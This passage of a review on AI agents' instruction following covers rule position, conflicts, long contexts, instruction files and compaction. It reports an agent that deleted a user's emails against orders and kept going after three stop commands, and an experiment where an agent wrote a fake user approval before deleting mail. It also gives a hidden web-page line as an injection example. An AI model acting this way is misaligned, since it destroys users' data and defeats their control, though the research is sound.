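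Yu and colleagues reached a similar gain, up to 15.2%, by scaling a single internal channel that tracks position. Correction has limits even for documents, according to a later paper, *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026). These methods also require access to the model's internal computations. Developers who rent a model through a commercial service don't have that access and can only change the prompt.

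### What newer models do with facts

The U-shaped curve no longer reliably describes how models find facts. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start, which is closer to a slope than a U. Some models, including Llama 3, still tended to do better with facts at the start.

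At moderate lengths, position has little effect on recent models. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models on invented facts placed 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through a text. Up to about 64,000 tokens, the models answered 98 to 100% of the questions correctly. Even if every error behind a 98% score concerned a fact in the middle, accuracy there would still be around 94%.

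Accuracy varied more in longer texts. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 recalled 67% to 87% of the facts and Gemini 3.5 Flash recalled 93% to 100%, depending on how the text was formatted. These figures combine all three depths, so they don't show whether recall is worst in the middle of a text that nears the context limit.

### From facts to rules

A model that can find any fact in its context window may still neglect a rule in the same place, because a question about a fact contains a cue for finding it. If someone asks which star the Flasb system has, the name "Flasb" also appears beside the answer, so the query and the key match easily. When an agent writes a command to clear a folder, nobody mentions the rule "ask before deleting anything". The rule has to influence the command without that cue, possibly dozens of times in a session.

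Attention matters for rules as well. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a very small Qwen model wrote 2,048-token replies under the system prompt "answer only in French". Only 31% of the replies stayed in French throughout, but 94% did when the experimenters increased the model's attention to the system prompt. In a larger version of the model that had to keep writing to a fixed length, the same increase had the side effect of raising the share of replies whose second half discussed the instruction itself from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

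*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) is the most direct test of position in an instruction file. McMillan used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and a 250-line CLAUDE.md. One line was an instruction to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan tested that line in five positions, with 50 sessions per position spread over five programming tasks. Without the file, the agent added the comment to none of 524 functions.

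| Line of the file | Functions with the comment |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

The differences in compliance between positions are small enough to be chance (p = 0.83), and compliance did not drop when the rule was in the middle. The experiment could rule out effects of more than about six percentage points, but not smaller ones. Moving the rule between the middle and the end of files with 100 or 500 lines also made no detectable difference. The task had a much larger effect. The agent complied in 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics page and in 45.1% when it reworked a sidebar.

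*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports a similar result for lists of ten instructions. Compliance did not vary consistently with an instruction's place in the list, and models generally followed the middle instructions just as well as the first and last.

These two studies moved rules over short distances. A 250-line file is probably a few thousand tokens long, and Claude Code puts all of it near the beginning of the prompt, so lines 2 and 250 are both early once the agent has opened some source files. The results give little support to the advice that putting important rules at the top of a file makes the model follow them better. Putting them there still protects them from truncation, because Claude Code keeps only the beginning of an overlong MEMORY.md.

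### System prompt or user message

Moving a rule from the system prompt to a user message changes its role as well as its position, and the effect varies by model. Eliav asked models to write a short essay while following up to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, and put the same list in either the system prompt or the user message. With 160 rules, putting the list in the user message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for the larger Qwen model. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for the smaller Qwen model. Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. The rules came before the essay task in both versions, so the comparison mostly tests role rather than position.

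An instruction's position can matter more for models that produce speech. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), most of these models failed to follow instructions about speaking style in the system prompt and did better when the same instructions came in a user message. When the system prompt specified a speaking speed, the models followed it at about the rate expected by chance.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested instructions about working method, such as opening files one at a time instead of in a batch, by putting them in the system prompt, a user message or a tool's description, or by repeating them. Compliance was lowest for tool descriptions, at 26%, and was apparently 55% for the other placements. Position accounted for 8.9% of the variation in compliance, and the wording of the request for 35.8%. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, are now old.

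Moving an instruction to a different turn can also have opposite effects in different models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) measured how often models abandon an answer when a user challenges it. Moving an instruction from the second turn to the first raised that rate by 14.3 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B, though that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.085). In another small model, the same move lowered the rate by 7.8 points.

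### When two instructions conflict

The effect of position is clearest when a model must choose between instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built 1,080 scenarios in which no reply could satisfy every instruction. In one, the operator's policy, the repository's configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note each required a different style for field names, such as `camelCase` or `snake_case`. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. Laddha and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied the instructions' order, role and division into messages.

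The study covers almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, most of which were tested both with and without written reasoning. The table gives the range for each family as a share of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

| What happened | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The first of two lines in the same message won | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
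| The first of two lines in separate messages won | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| A line in the opening system or developer message beat a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

When two instructions in the same message conflict, the model usually follows the first. That advantage shrinks or reverses when the instructions are in separate messages. A test that puts both in one message can therefore be misleading about what happens when a user contradicts the system prompt several turns later.

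Both Qwen families usually broke an opening rule in the system prompt when a later line contradicted it. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developer messages above user messages, usually followed the opening rule. The smaller gpt-oss model, however, often took no action, and it followed the opening rule in only 35% of all usable replies.

The system role could even be a disadvantage. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed an opening policy 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it came in the system or developer message than when the same labelled text came in a user message. The role may not be the whole cause, because these models also receive their tool definitions in the system or developer message, alongside the policy. No model showed the drop in tasks about output format, which had no such tools.

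Qwen 3 followed the later of two conflicting instructions less often when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model may treat an instruction after the task as a correction to it.

Codex joins its AGENTS.md files into one text and relies on the model to give the later rule more weight. But when two lines in a single developer message conflicted, the two gpt-oss models followed the second only 29% and 33% of the time. Codex's current models may behave differently, and real files give more context than a single line. A team that relies on a folder's rule to override a general one would still do better to remove the contradiction.

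A conflict between instructions does not always change what an agent does. McMillan added an AGENTS.md file that banned ordinary comments inside functions, which contradicted the `// @tracked` rule. Compliance was 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. The `// @tracked` rule was more specific than the ban, which may explain why these results differ from those of Laddha and colleagues, whose competing lines were equally specific.

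The user is unlikely to learn that a model has dropped an instruction. When models were given two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9% of their replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, based on a search for typical phrases.

### Repeating a rule late

A model is more likely to follow a policy when it comes after the competing instruction. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, this placement raised the policy's success rate by 20 to 48 percentage points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss. When a developer message came last, gpt-oss followed it in about 88% of conflicts. On Qwen 3, the later policy still lost more often than it won in seven of the ten configurations.

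A late position also strengthens instructions the model should not follow. If an agent reads a web page with the hidden line "delete the old folder first", that line comes after the system prompt and the user's request, so a model that favours the latest message will also favour the attacker's line.

Late placement can also conflict with caching, which covers only the unchanged beginning of a prompt. Suppose each step of a session adds 1,000 tokens. If the harness rewrites a rule in the system prompt at the eightieth call, the provider must reprocess about 80,000 tokens.

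Adding a copy at the end avoids this, because everything before it stays the same. A 30-token reminder after every ten calls would add ten copies over 100 calls, or 300 tokens. Because each copy is resent with every later call, the total comes to 13,500 tokens, less than 0.3% of the roughly five million tokens the session processes. Leaving the old copies in place takes less processing than deleting the previous one each time to save space, because a deletion changes the prompt from that point on and the provider has to process the last 10,000 tokens again.

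Repetition works only for short rules. The files in the earlier example take up 37,500 tokens, so ten copies would take up 375,000, more than a 200,000-token window can hold. The full files therefore belong at the beginning of the prompt, in the part that stays the same, with a short reminder later for the few rules where a lapse would do lasting harm. For the family's photo folder, the harness could add "ask before deleting anything" right after a request to tidy up, when the agent is about to choose its commands.

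## How long conversations and long rule lists weaken instructions

A model can follow a rule less reliably as a session goes on, even if the whole rule is still in the context window. The surrounding text may grow, making the rule a smaller part of what the model reads, or the number of rules may grow, so the model has to satisfy more of them at once. Often both happen, as when the family's photo agent reads thousands of file names over an evening while the father keeps adding rules.

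Experimenters separate the effects of conversation length and the number of rules by holding one constant and increasing the other. The separation is never perfect, because a longer conversation also puts an early rule further from the end of the context, and a rule's position can affect how well the model follows it.

### The same task in a longer text

*Context Rot* (2025), a report from the retrieval-software company Chroma, measured how 18 models lose accuracy as the input grows, an effect called context rot. The tasks stayed equally hard at every input length.

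In the main test, the model had to search essays or scientific papers for one sentence containing writing advice from a college classmate. Chroma wrote eight versions of that sentence, some nearly repeating the wording of the question and others resembling it only loosely. On short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the loose versions. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the loose versions than for the close ones. The sentence's position in the input made no notable difference.

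A similar test, NoLiMa, removed all shared wording between question and answer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that 13 models did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them had lost more than half their accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Standing instructions also usually share no wording with the requests they apply to.

Chroma also added sentences that almost answered the question, such as advice from a professor instead of a classmate. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with the length of the input. An agent's context can easily contain something similar, such as an outdated version of a rule in a memory file. Chroma did not test rules, so a similar effect on them is only a guess.

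The structure of the surrounding text mattered as well as its length. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the essays than when it left them in order, and Chroma has no explanation for this.

Another test used 306 questions about a user's past chats. Models answered from either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model family did better with the short version. Letting the models reason first improved results with both versions but didn't close the gap. With the full history, Claude models often replied that the information was missing when it was there.

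In the test closest to following an instruction, models copied a list of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single different word among the repeats. The lists ran from 25 to 10,000 words. Every model copied less accurately as the list grew, and some kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit. But the reply grew with the list, so the test measured how well models handle long outputs as well as long inputs.

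These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current models may not lose accuracy at the same lengths.

### Rules that fade during a conversation

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in a scripted session about a faulty web application. At the second turn, the model opened a file containing eight rules about the form of its replies. The user then kept asking it to continue the investigation. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule. Most combinations of model, report turn and condition had 30 trials.

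Gamage concludes that as a conversation gets longer, models become less likely to obey prohibitions but keep following requirements. The table shows the share of reports that followed each rule, for two of the four models that have per-rule results.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Qwen 3.5, turn 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No bullet points | 73% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
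| No code blocks | 100% | 53% | 100% | 93% |
| No headings | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| No first person | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 100% | 47% | 33% |

The conclusion is broader than these results support. Both models largely stopped following the ban on bullet points, and Mistral followed the ban on code blocks less consistently, but the other prohibitions mostly held. Qwen also did badly on one requirement from the start. More likely, models become less likely to follow a rule over a conversation when the task strongly encourages breaking it. Bullet points and code samples are natural in a detailed incident report, whereas the word "however" is rarely needed.

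Another experiment suggests that prohibitions are not generally weak. Kutomanov describes work by Mittal, who combined formatting rules with increasingly difficult tasks. Compliance fell by 2 to 21%, and by up to 50% for rules about the end of the reply, but it hardly fell for prohibitions.

Between turns 5 and 25, the share of reports that broke at least one rule rose in seven of the 12 models Gamage tested, fell in three and stayed the same in two. The two unchanged models were Gemma 4 31B, which followed every rule in every trial without added tools, and GPT-4o mini, which broke at least one rule every time.

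Gamage's explanation is that the rule receives less attention as more text competes with it, but Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot rule out another explanation, that models imitate their own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model another example to follow. A reply without bullet points gives it no visible example, and a reply with them gives it an example of breaking the rule. If imitation is the main cause, correcting the first violation could matter more than repeating the rule later.

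The experiment also tested whether extra text alone weakened compliance with the rules. In a second condition, Gamage added the definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens. At turn 5, this lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50%, but by turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without the definitions. A third condition, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, used slightly longer definitions with neutral content. Length accounted for 38% of the added failures in Gemini and none in Llama, so the subject of the text caused most of them. Across the whole data set, though, the number of tokens predicted failure, and the number of turns did not once Gamage controlled for tokens.

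No trial went much beyond 35,000 tokens. With a 200,000-token window, Hermes, one of the harnesses that compact earliest, would not summarise a conversation until it reached 100,000 tokens. A rule can therefore lose much of its effect long before compaction could delete it.

Compliance with the bullet-point rule fell below 50% after about 7 turns in Qwen and 11 in Mistral. Gamage recommends restating rules before that point, though none of the three conditions tested this. MMMT-IF, a 2024 test that Kutomanov summarises, provides better evidence that restating rules helps. Users introduced up to six rules about the form of the answers over dialogues of up to 20 turns. Average compliance fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. The models could evidently follow more of the rules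 than they did, and much of their difficulty was in finding rules scattered through the conversation.

Long conversations weaken instructions more when there are several rules to follow. In SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark with 50-turn conversations, compliance with a single rule fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, according to Kutomanov. With several rules from the start, it fell by more than 38%. Another model judged compliance, so the exact figures are less reliable than if a program had checked it.

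For coding agents, where a rule is written also affects how much it weakens. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) compared rules in a repository's policy files with rules that users added or replaced in their messages. The rules in policy files weakened significantly less over successive turns. The father's rule would therefore probably weaken less in a file than in the chat, even if he never starts a new session.

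### More rules at once

Models can become less accurate when they must track more items, even if the text gets no longer. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Wang and Sun in which a model read a stream of updates to named values and then had to give the latest value of each. When the text length was held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two names but right less than 5% of the time with 46.

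In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that had to include between 10 and 500 specific words, such as "accountability". Each word counted as one instruction, and a program checked whether it appeared. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%.

Compliance declined in three ways:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 instructions or more, then declined quickly and became less consistent.
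- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily over the whole range.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their compliance early and levelled off at 7 to 15%.

As the list grew, the models increasingly left words out instead of using a related form such as "accountable". Reasoning models also took much longer. For o4-mini, the time per report rose from 12 seconds with 10 instructions to 436 seconds with 250.

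Some of the difficulty came from the task itself. With 500 instructions, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. A model might have all 500 words in its context and still fail to fit them into a sensible report that short.

Instructions for real agents are longer and more varied. *AGENTIF* (2025) used actual system prompts and user requests and found that compliance generally fell as the instructions got longer or contained more constraints. Kutomanov reports that even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. Longer instructions usually contain more constraints, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

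Extra requirements can also make the underlying work harder. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had coding agents build the server side of web applications. They kept the required behaviour the same while adding more structural requirements, such as a particular architecture, a database, or a library for translating between program objects and database records. Across 80 new applications and 20 added features, the share of checks that capable agents' code passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points. Dente and colleagues analysed the errors and found that the leading causes were faulty database queries and misuse of such libraries. The agents made these mistakes while carrying out the requirements, so forgetting the requirements does not explain them.

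### Where the figure of 150 to 200 comes from

Advice on instruction files often includes the claim that models can follow only 150 to 200 instructions. An influential version appears in *Writing a good CLAUDE.md* (Kyle, 2025), a post on the website of the software company HumanLayer. Kyle wrote that leading reasoning models could follow about that many "with reasonable consistency", citing only "some research". Kyle also estimated that Claude Code's system prompt contained about 50 instructions, which would take up nearly a third of the limit before the user's file loaded.

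Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, heard in a conference talk about a limit of 150 to 200 instructions. Its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* traced the claim to the study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues. The study reports that the two best models stayed nearly perfect up to 150 instructions or more, and that models most favoured the instructions early in the list when there were 150–200. It never gives that range as a general limit. The popular claim may have merged the two findings.

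In any case, the figure is out of date. Arize repeated the test in May 2026 and obtained similar curves for three of the original models. Newer models still scored 100% with 500 words, so Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000. The newer models reached their limits in different ways:

| Model | Result with longer lists |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000 |
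| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half of the words at 5,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000, then often used up its output limit on reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip, then sometimes declined to finish |

Neither the old figure nor the new ones set a limit for an instruction file. A rule to include a word is unusually easy to keep track of, because the model can work through the list as it writes and has to satisfy each item only once. An agent can't check off a rule like "ask before deleting anything" in the same way.

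A model may also disregard a file for reasons unrelated to the number of rules. Kyle inspected the messages that Claude Code sent in 2025 and found that it introduced CLAUDE.md with a note that the contents might not be relevant, and that the model should not respond to them unless they were highly relevant to the task. Kyle inferred, but did not test, that rules with a narrow purpose make the model more likely to disregard the whole file.

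### When every rule has to hold

A high average can hide frequent violations. Suppose an instruction file has 150 rules and the agent follows each of them in 99% of tasks. If success on one rule has no bearing on success on another, the probability that the agent follows all of them is

0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

If an agent had 150 rules and followed each one 99% of the time, with independent failures, it would break an average of only 1.5 rules per task but at least one rule in 78% of tasks. To follow all 150 in 90% of tasks, it would have to follow each rule about 99.93% of the time, breaking it only once in roughly 1,400 tasks.

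Kutomanov reports that in Eliav's tests with 80 rules, almost none of the replies from any of the five models followed every rule. The same arithmetic helps explain this result, since a model that follows each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time would produce a perfect reply less than 2% of the time.

Real rules may not be independent. If an agent follows each of 150 rules 99% of the time, the probability that it follows all of them in a given task could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 99%. It would be 99% if all the failures occurred in the same 1% of tasks, for example because the agent ignored the whole file in those tasks, and 0 if the failures were spread so that every task had at least one. Competing rules lower this probability. For example, an agent told to keep replies under 50 words and to explain every change will often break one rule to follow the other.

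The success rate for each rule also changes as the list grows. Kutomanov tested rules that could not conflict, each requiring the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The share of correct replacements still fell as the number of rules rose. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, kept that share at 95% with up to about 37 rules, or about 18 when the words to replace were packed as densely as possible. Multiplying success rates from tests of each rule alone therefore tends to overestimate how often a model will follow the whole list.

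It also matters which rules are on the list. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gives GPT-4o's success rate on 15 kinds of instruction, each tested by itself. The model always obeyed a ban on commas but met a requirement for how many times a specific character appears only 62% of the time. Multiplying the 15 rates gives about a 20% chance of following all 15 instructions. Without the three weakest, which all involve counting characters or sentences, the product rises to 53%. Removing three rules that the model always followed would not change it.

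Kyle's advice to leave code style to a formatter makes sense for the same reason. A formatter applies a line-length rule every time, whereas GPT-4o met a limit on characters per line 87% of the time in one of the same paper's programming tests.

An agent's chance of following all its rules depends on how often they apply. If only 20 of the 150 rules apply to a task, the chance of following them all is 82%. A single rule can also apply many times in a session. If the photo agent asks before deleting 99% of the time and has 100 occasions to delete something, it has only a 37% chance of asking every time, again assuming independence. A violation is therefore more likely in a long session, even if the agent follows the rule as reliably at the end as at the start.

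### Whether instruction files help coding agents

If long inputs and extra rules both weaken instructions, an instruction file is worth including in the prompt only if its benefits outweigh that harm. Three studies from 2026 compared coding agents with and without such a file.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (January 2026), Lulla, Zhang and colleagues ran Codex on 124 small code changes from 10 repositories. With AGENTS.md present, the median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The median total token count, which is mostly input, rose by about 1%. The researchers did not test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 of the results only to check that the agent had made a real attempt.

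*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) followed in February and did measure correctness. It tested Claude Code, Codex with two models, and Qwen Code. One set of 300 tasks came from popular repositories without instruction files, so the agents generated the files. Another set of 138 tasks came from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had already written such files, averaging 641 words.

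Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference to task success. Model-written files lowered success by 0.5 percentage points and raised costs by 20% on the first set, and by 2 points and 23% on the second. Developers' own files raised success by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and raised costs by about 19%.

The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. They also ran more tests and searched and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Repository overviews did not help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini used steps to look for instruction files that were already in its context. File length had no significant effect on task success.

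The two studies seem to disagree about efficiency, partly because they measured different things. Time and output tokens can fall while the total cost stays much the same. Lulla and colleagues also used only changes of at most 100 lines and files that described the project's structure and conventions. These differences don't fully explain the disagreement, because the agents in the February study took more steps with a file than without one.

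Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared ways of delivering the instructions. Claude Code worked on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: with no file, with AGENTS.md always in the prompt, and with a hint to consult a set of notes when needed. Hidden tests determined whether each of the 288 valid runs succeeded.

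| Instructions available | Claude Code, tasks solved | Codex, tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes fetched on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study was too small to detect moderate ones. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The comparison between the file and the notes is weaker still, because in two repositories the notes were 10 to 18 times as long as AGENTS.md and contained different material.

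The failed attempts suggest why the files made so little difference. Khatri examined runs in which the code failed only a few tests. In one, the task called for refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. This was a design mistake that no line in the project's AGENTS.md would have corrected. Khatri tried the real file on two such tasks, and it never turned a consistent failure into a success.

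Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because each used one family of agents, and different tasks were borderline in difficulty for each family. This explanation cannot be right as stated, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents, including Codex, from three developers.

### Why task success is a poor measure of compliance

Tests like those in the last two studies run the finished code and check what it does, but many standing instructions cover how the agent works, what it must leave alone, or when it should ask. McMillan's rule about adding `// @tracked` to every function, for example, has no effect on how a program runs, so an agent that never adds the comment can pass the same tests as one that always does.

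An agent can also break a serious rule and still complete its task. For example, it might submit a correct fix after testing its code on the production database, even though the instruction file forbids this. Following the rules can even lower an agent's score, because in a benchmark with no person present, an agent that stops to ask for permission may never finish.

In Khatri's results, an instruction file may have changed how Claude Code worked without changing the outcome. The instructions for one repository warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with AGENTS.md in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the notes. A count of solved tasks would not show this difference, which comes from four tasks and could be chance (p = 0.25).

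Compliance should be measured separately, as the number of times the agent followed a rule divided by the number of times the rule applied. The figures for `uv` from Gloaguen and colleagues come close to this and show that the file changed the agents' behaviour, but they do not show how often an agent used `uv` when it should have. They also concern a request to use a tool, and the log records when an agent does so. To test a prohibition, the experimenter has to create situations in which the agent is likely to break it and check whether it does.

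A maintainer can reasonably use the success rates to decide whether an overview of the repository is worth its tokens, because an overview is meant to help the agent solve tasks. The success rates don't show whether the file should keep a rule such as "never write to the production database". To test that rule, the maintainer would have to give the agent tasks that are easiest to finish by writing to that database, with a harmless copy in its place, and compare the agent's behaviour with and without the rule.

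## Which instructions are lost when a conversation is summarised

Compaction can remove a rule from an agent's context window, and the agent then continues the task as if it had never received the rule. This differs from neglecting a rule late in a long session, when the rule is still in the window. The best-known case of a rule lost through compaction dates from February 2026.

### The deleted inbox

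In posts on X quoted by Willison (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, describes asking an OpenClaw agent to check an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing and telling it to stop three times by 6:03, while it kept running commands to delete more. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

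*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue's workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which Yue blamed for the agent losing the original instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that Yue had given the instruction only in the chat, and that a rule in MEMORY.md would have survived compaction.

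This explanation is plausible, but none of these accounts includes the summary, so they don't show directly that the order was missing from it. Yue also considered another cause in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction that turned up in the agent's files, but had possibly missed one. The loss of the first order also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three more orders to stop. The harness may have held those messages while the agent was still running commands.

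The agent's own account doesn't show whether the rule was still in its context when it deleted the emails. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the order not to act without approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue's question restated the rule, so the agent could have given that answer even if the rule had been lost.

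### Compaction, retention and compliance

To find out how often this happens, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Compaction*, began with a formal definition. Let *H* be the conversation so far, *L* the size of the model's context window, and *α* a fraction that the harness sets. Compaction starts when

length of *H* ≥ *α* × *L*

The harness then passes *H* to a compactor *C* and replaces *H* with the result, *C*(*H*), in every later call to the model. With a window of 128,000 tokens and *α* = 0.8, compaction happens at about 102,000 tokens. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever the compactor discards no longer reaches the model unless the harness loads it again from somewhere else.

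Wang and colleagues study rules that a user gives in the chat for the rest of the session. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Sarah that the user will be late, and adds that from now on it must show every draft before sending. The task ends once the agent has sent the email. The rule about drafts applies to every later message, but the agent doesn't need it to write this email. A compactor that focuses on unfinished work can therefore keep everything needed to continue and still drop the rule.

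The experimenters measure retention and compliance. Retention is 1 if the compacted text still states the rule, even in different words, and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-5.4 assigned these scores, and a person who checked 50 summaries agreed every time. To measure compliance, the experimenters send the model requests to which the rule applies. The compliance rate is the share of these requests to which the model responds as the rule requires.

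### Repeating the incident in an experiment

Wang and colleagues built an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), mostly from the public archive of the energy company Enron. They gave the model gpt-oss-120b tools for listing, reading, deleting and sending mail. In the first message, the user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but said "don't act until I tell you to". Whenever the agent stopped using its tools, a script prompted it to keep going. The agent never received approval to delete anything, and the delete command did not require confirmation.

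The harness compacted the conversation once, when it passed 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues collected 20 runs up to that point and continued each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Go on," for a total of 100 sessions. They then repeated all 100 from the same summaries, restating the user's order after the summary.

No run contained a deletion before compaction. The table shows what happened afterwards.

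| Sessions after compaction | With an unapproved deletion | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All, continuing from the summary alone | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Those whose summary had dropped the order | 28 of 75 | 37% |
| Those whose summary had kept the order | 2 of 25 | 8% |
| All, with the order restated after the summary | 13 of 100 | 13% |

The gap between 37% and 8% is large but based on few cases. Only five of the 20 summaries, each used to start five sessions, had kept the order, and those five may have been better in other ways. The fall from 30% to 13% is firmer evidence, because both sets of sessions began from the same summaries, with the same emails still in the mailbox. The fall therefore can't be explained by agents being more likely to start deleting near the end of the job, which is a possible objection to the comparison with the period before compaction.

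Restating the order did not stop every deletion. In one of the 13 remaining failures, the agent wrote a statement resembling an approval from the user and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time, eventually removing eight emails. The agent broke a rule that was in its context window, so a better summary would not have prevented these failures.

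### How often a summary keeps the rule

The wider benchmark by Wang and colleagues is called CONPACT; an earlier version of the paper used the name COMPINT. It combines 15 rules with 50 long histories from each of three sources, which makes 750 cases per source. The histories are about 100,000 tokens long:

- The chat histories join about 128 separate ChatGPT conversations each, with 257 user messages on average.
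- The agent histories join about seven sessions of the Hermes harness, with nine user messages.
- The research histories each come from one long web search, with a single user message at the start.

In the main test, the rule appeared once, in the first user message, after the words "For the rest of this session". The table shows the share of rules that were still present after compaction. The "Anthropic prompt" is an instruction to summarise anything helpful, including the state of the work and the next steps. The "Pi prompt", which OpenClaw uses, has a fixed list of headings, including one for constraints and preferences.

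| Compactor | Chat | Agent sessions | Research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 2.0% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 0.0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
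| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

Wang and colleagues report an average retention of 17%, the mean of these 24 figures, but this is a poor guide to any particular product. GPT-5.4 mini averages 50%, even though its histories were longer, at about 220,000 tokens. Without that model, the average falls to 6%. The average also includes a method that keeps only the last five turns, which could hardly have preserved a rule given in the first message of a long conversation.

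A heading for constraints improved retention in the agent and research histories, raising it from 26% to 98% for GPT-5.4 mini in research sessions. But in the chat histories, both models kept fewer rules with the heading than without it. Codex's compaction prompt, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, also asks for "constraints, or user preferences". Wang and colleagues didn't test that prompt, but their results give no reason to assume such a request is enough.

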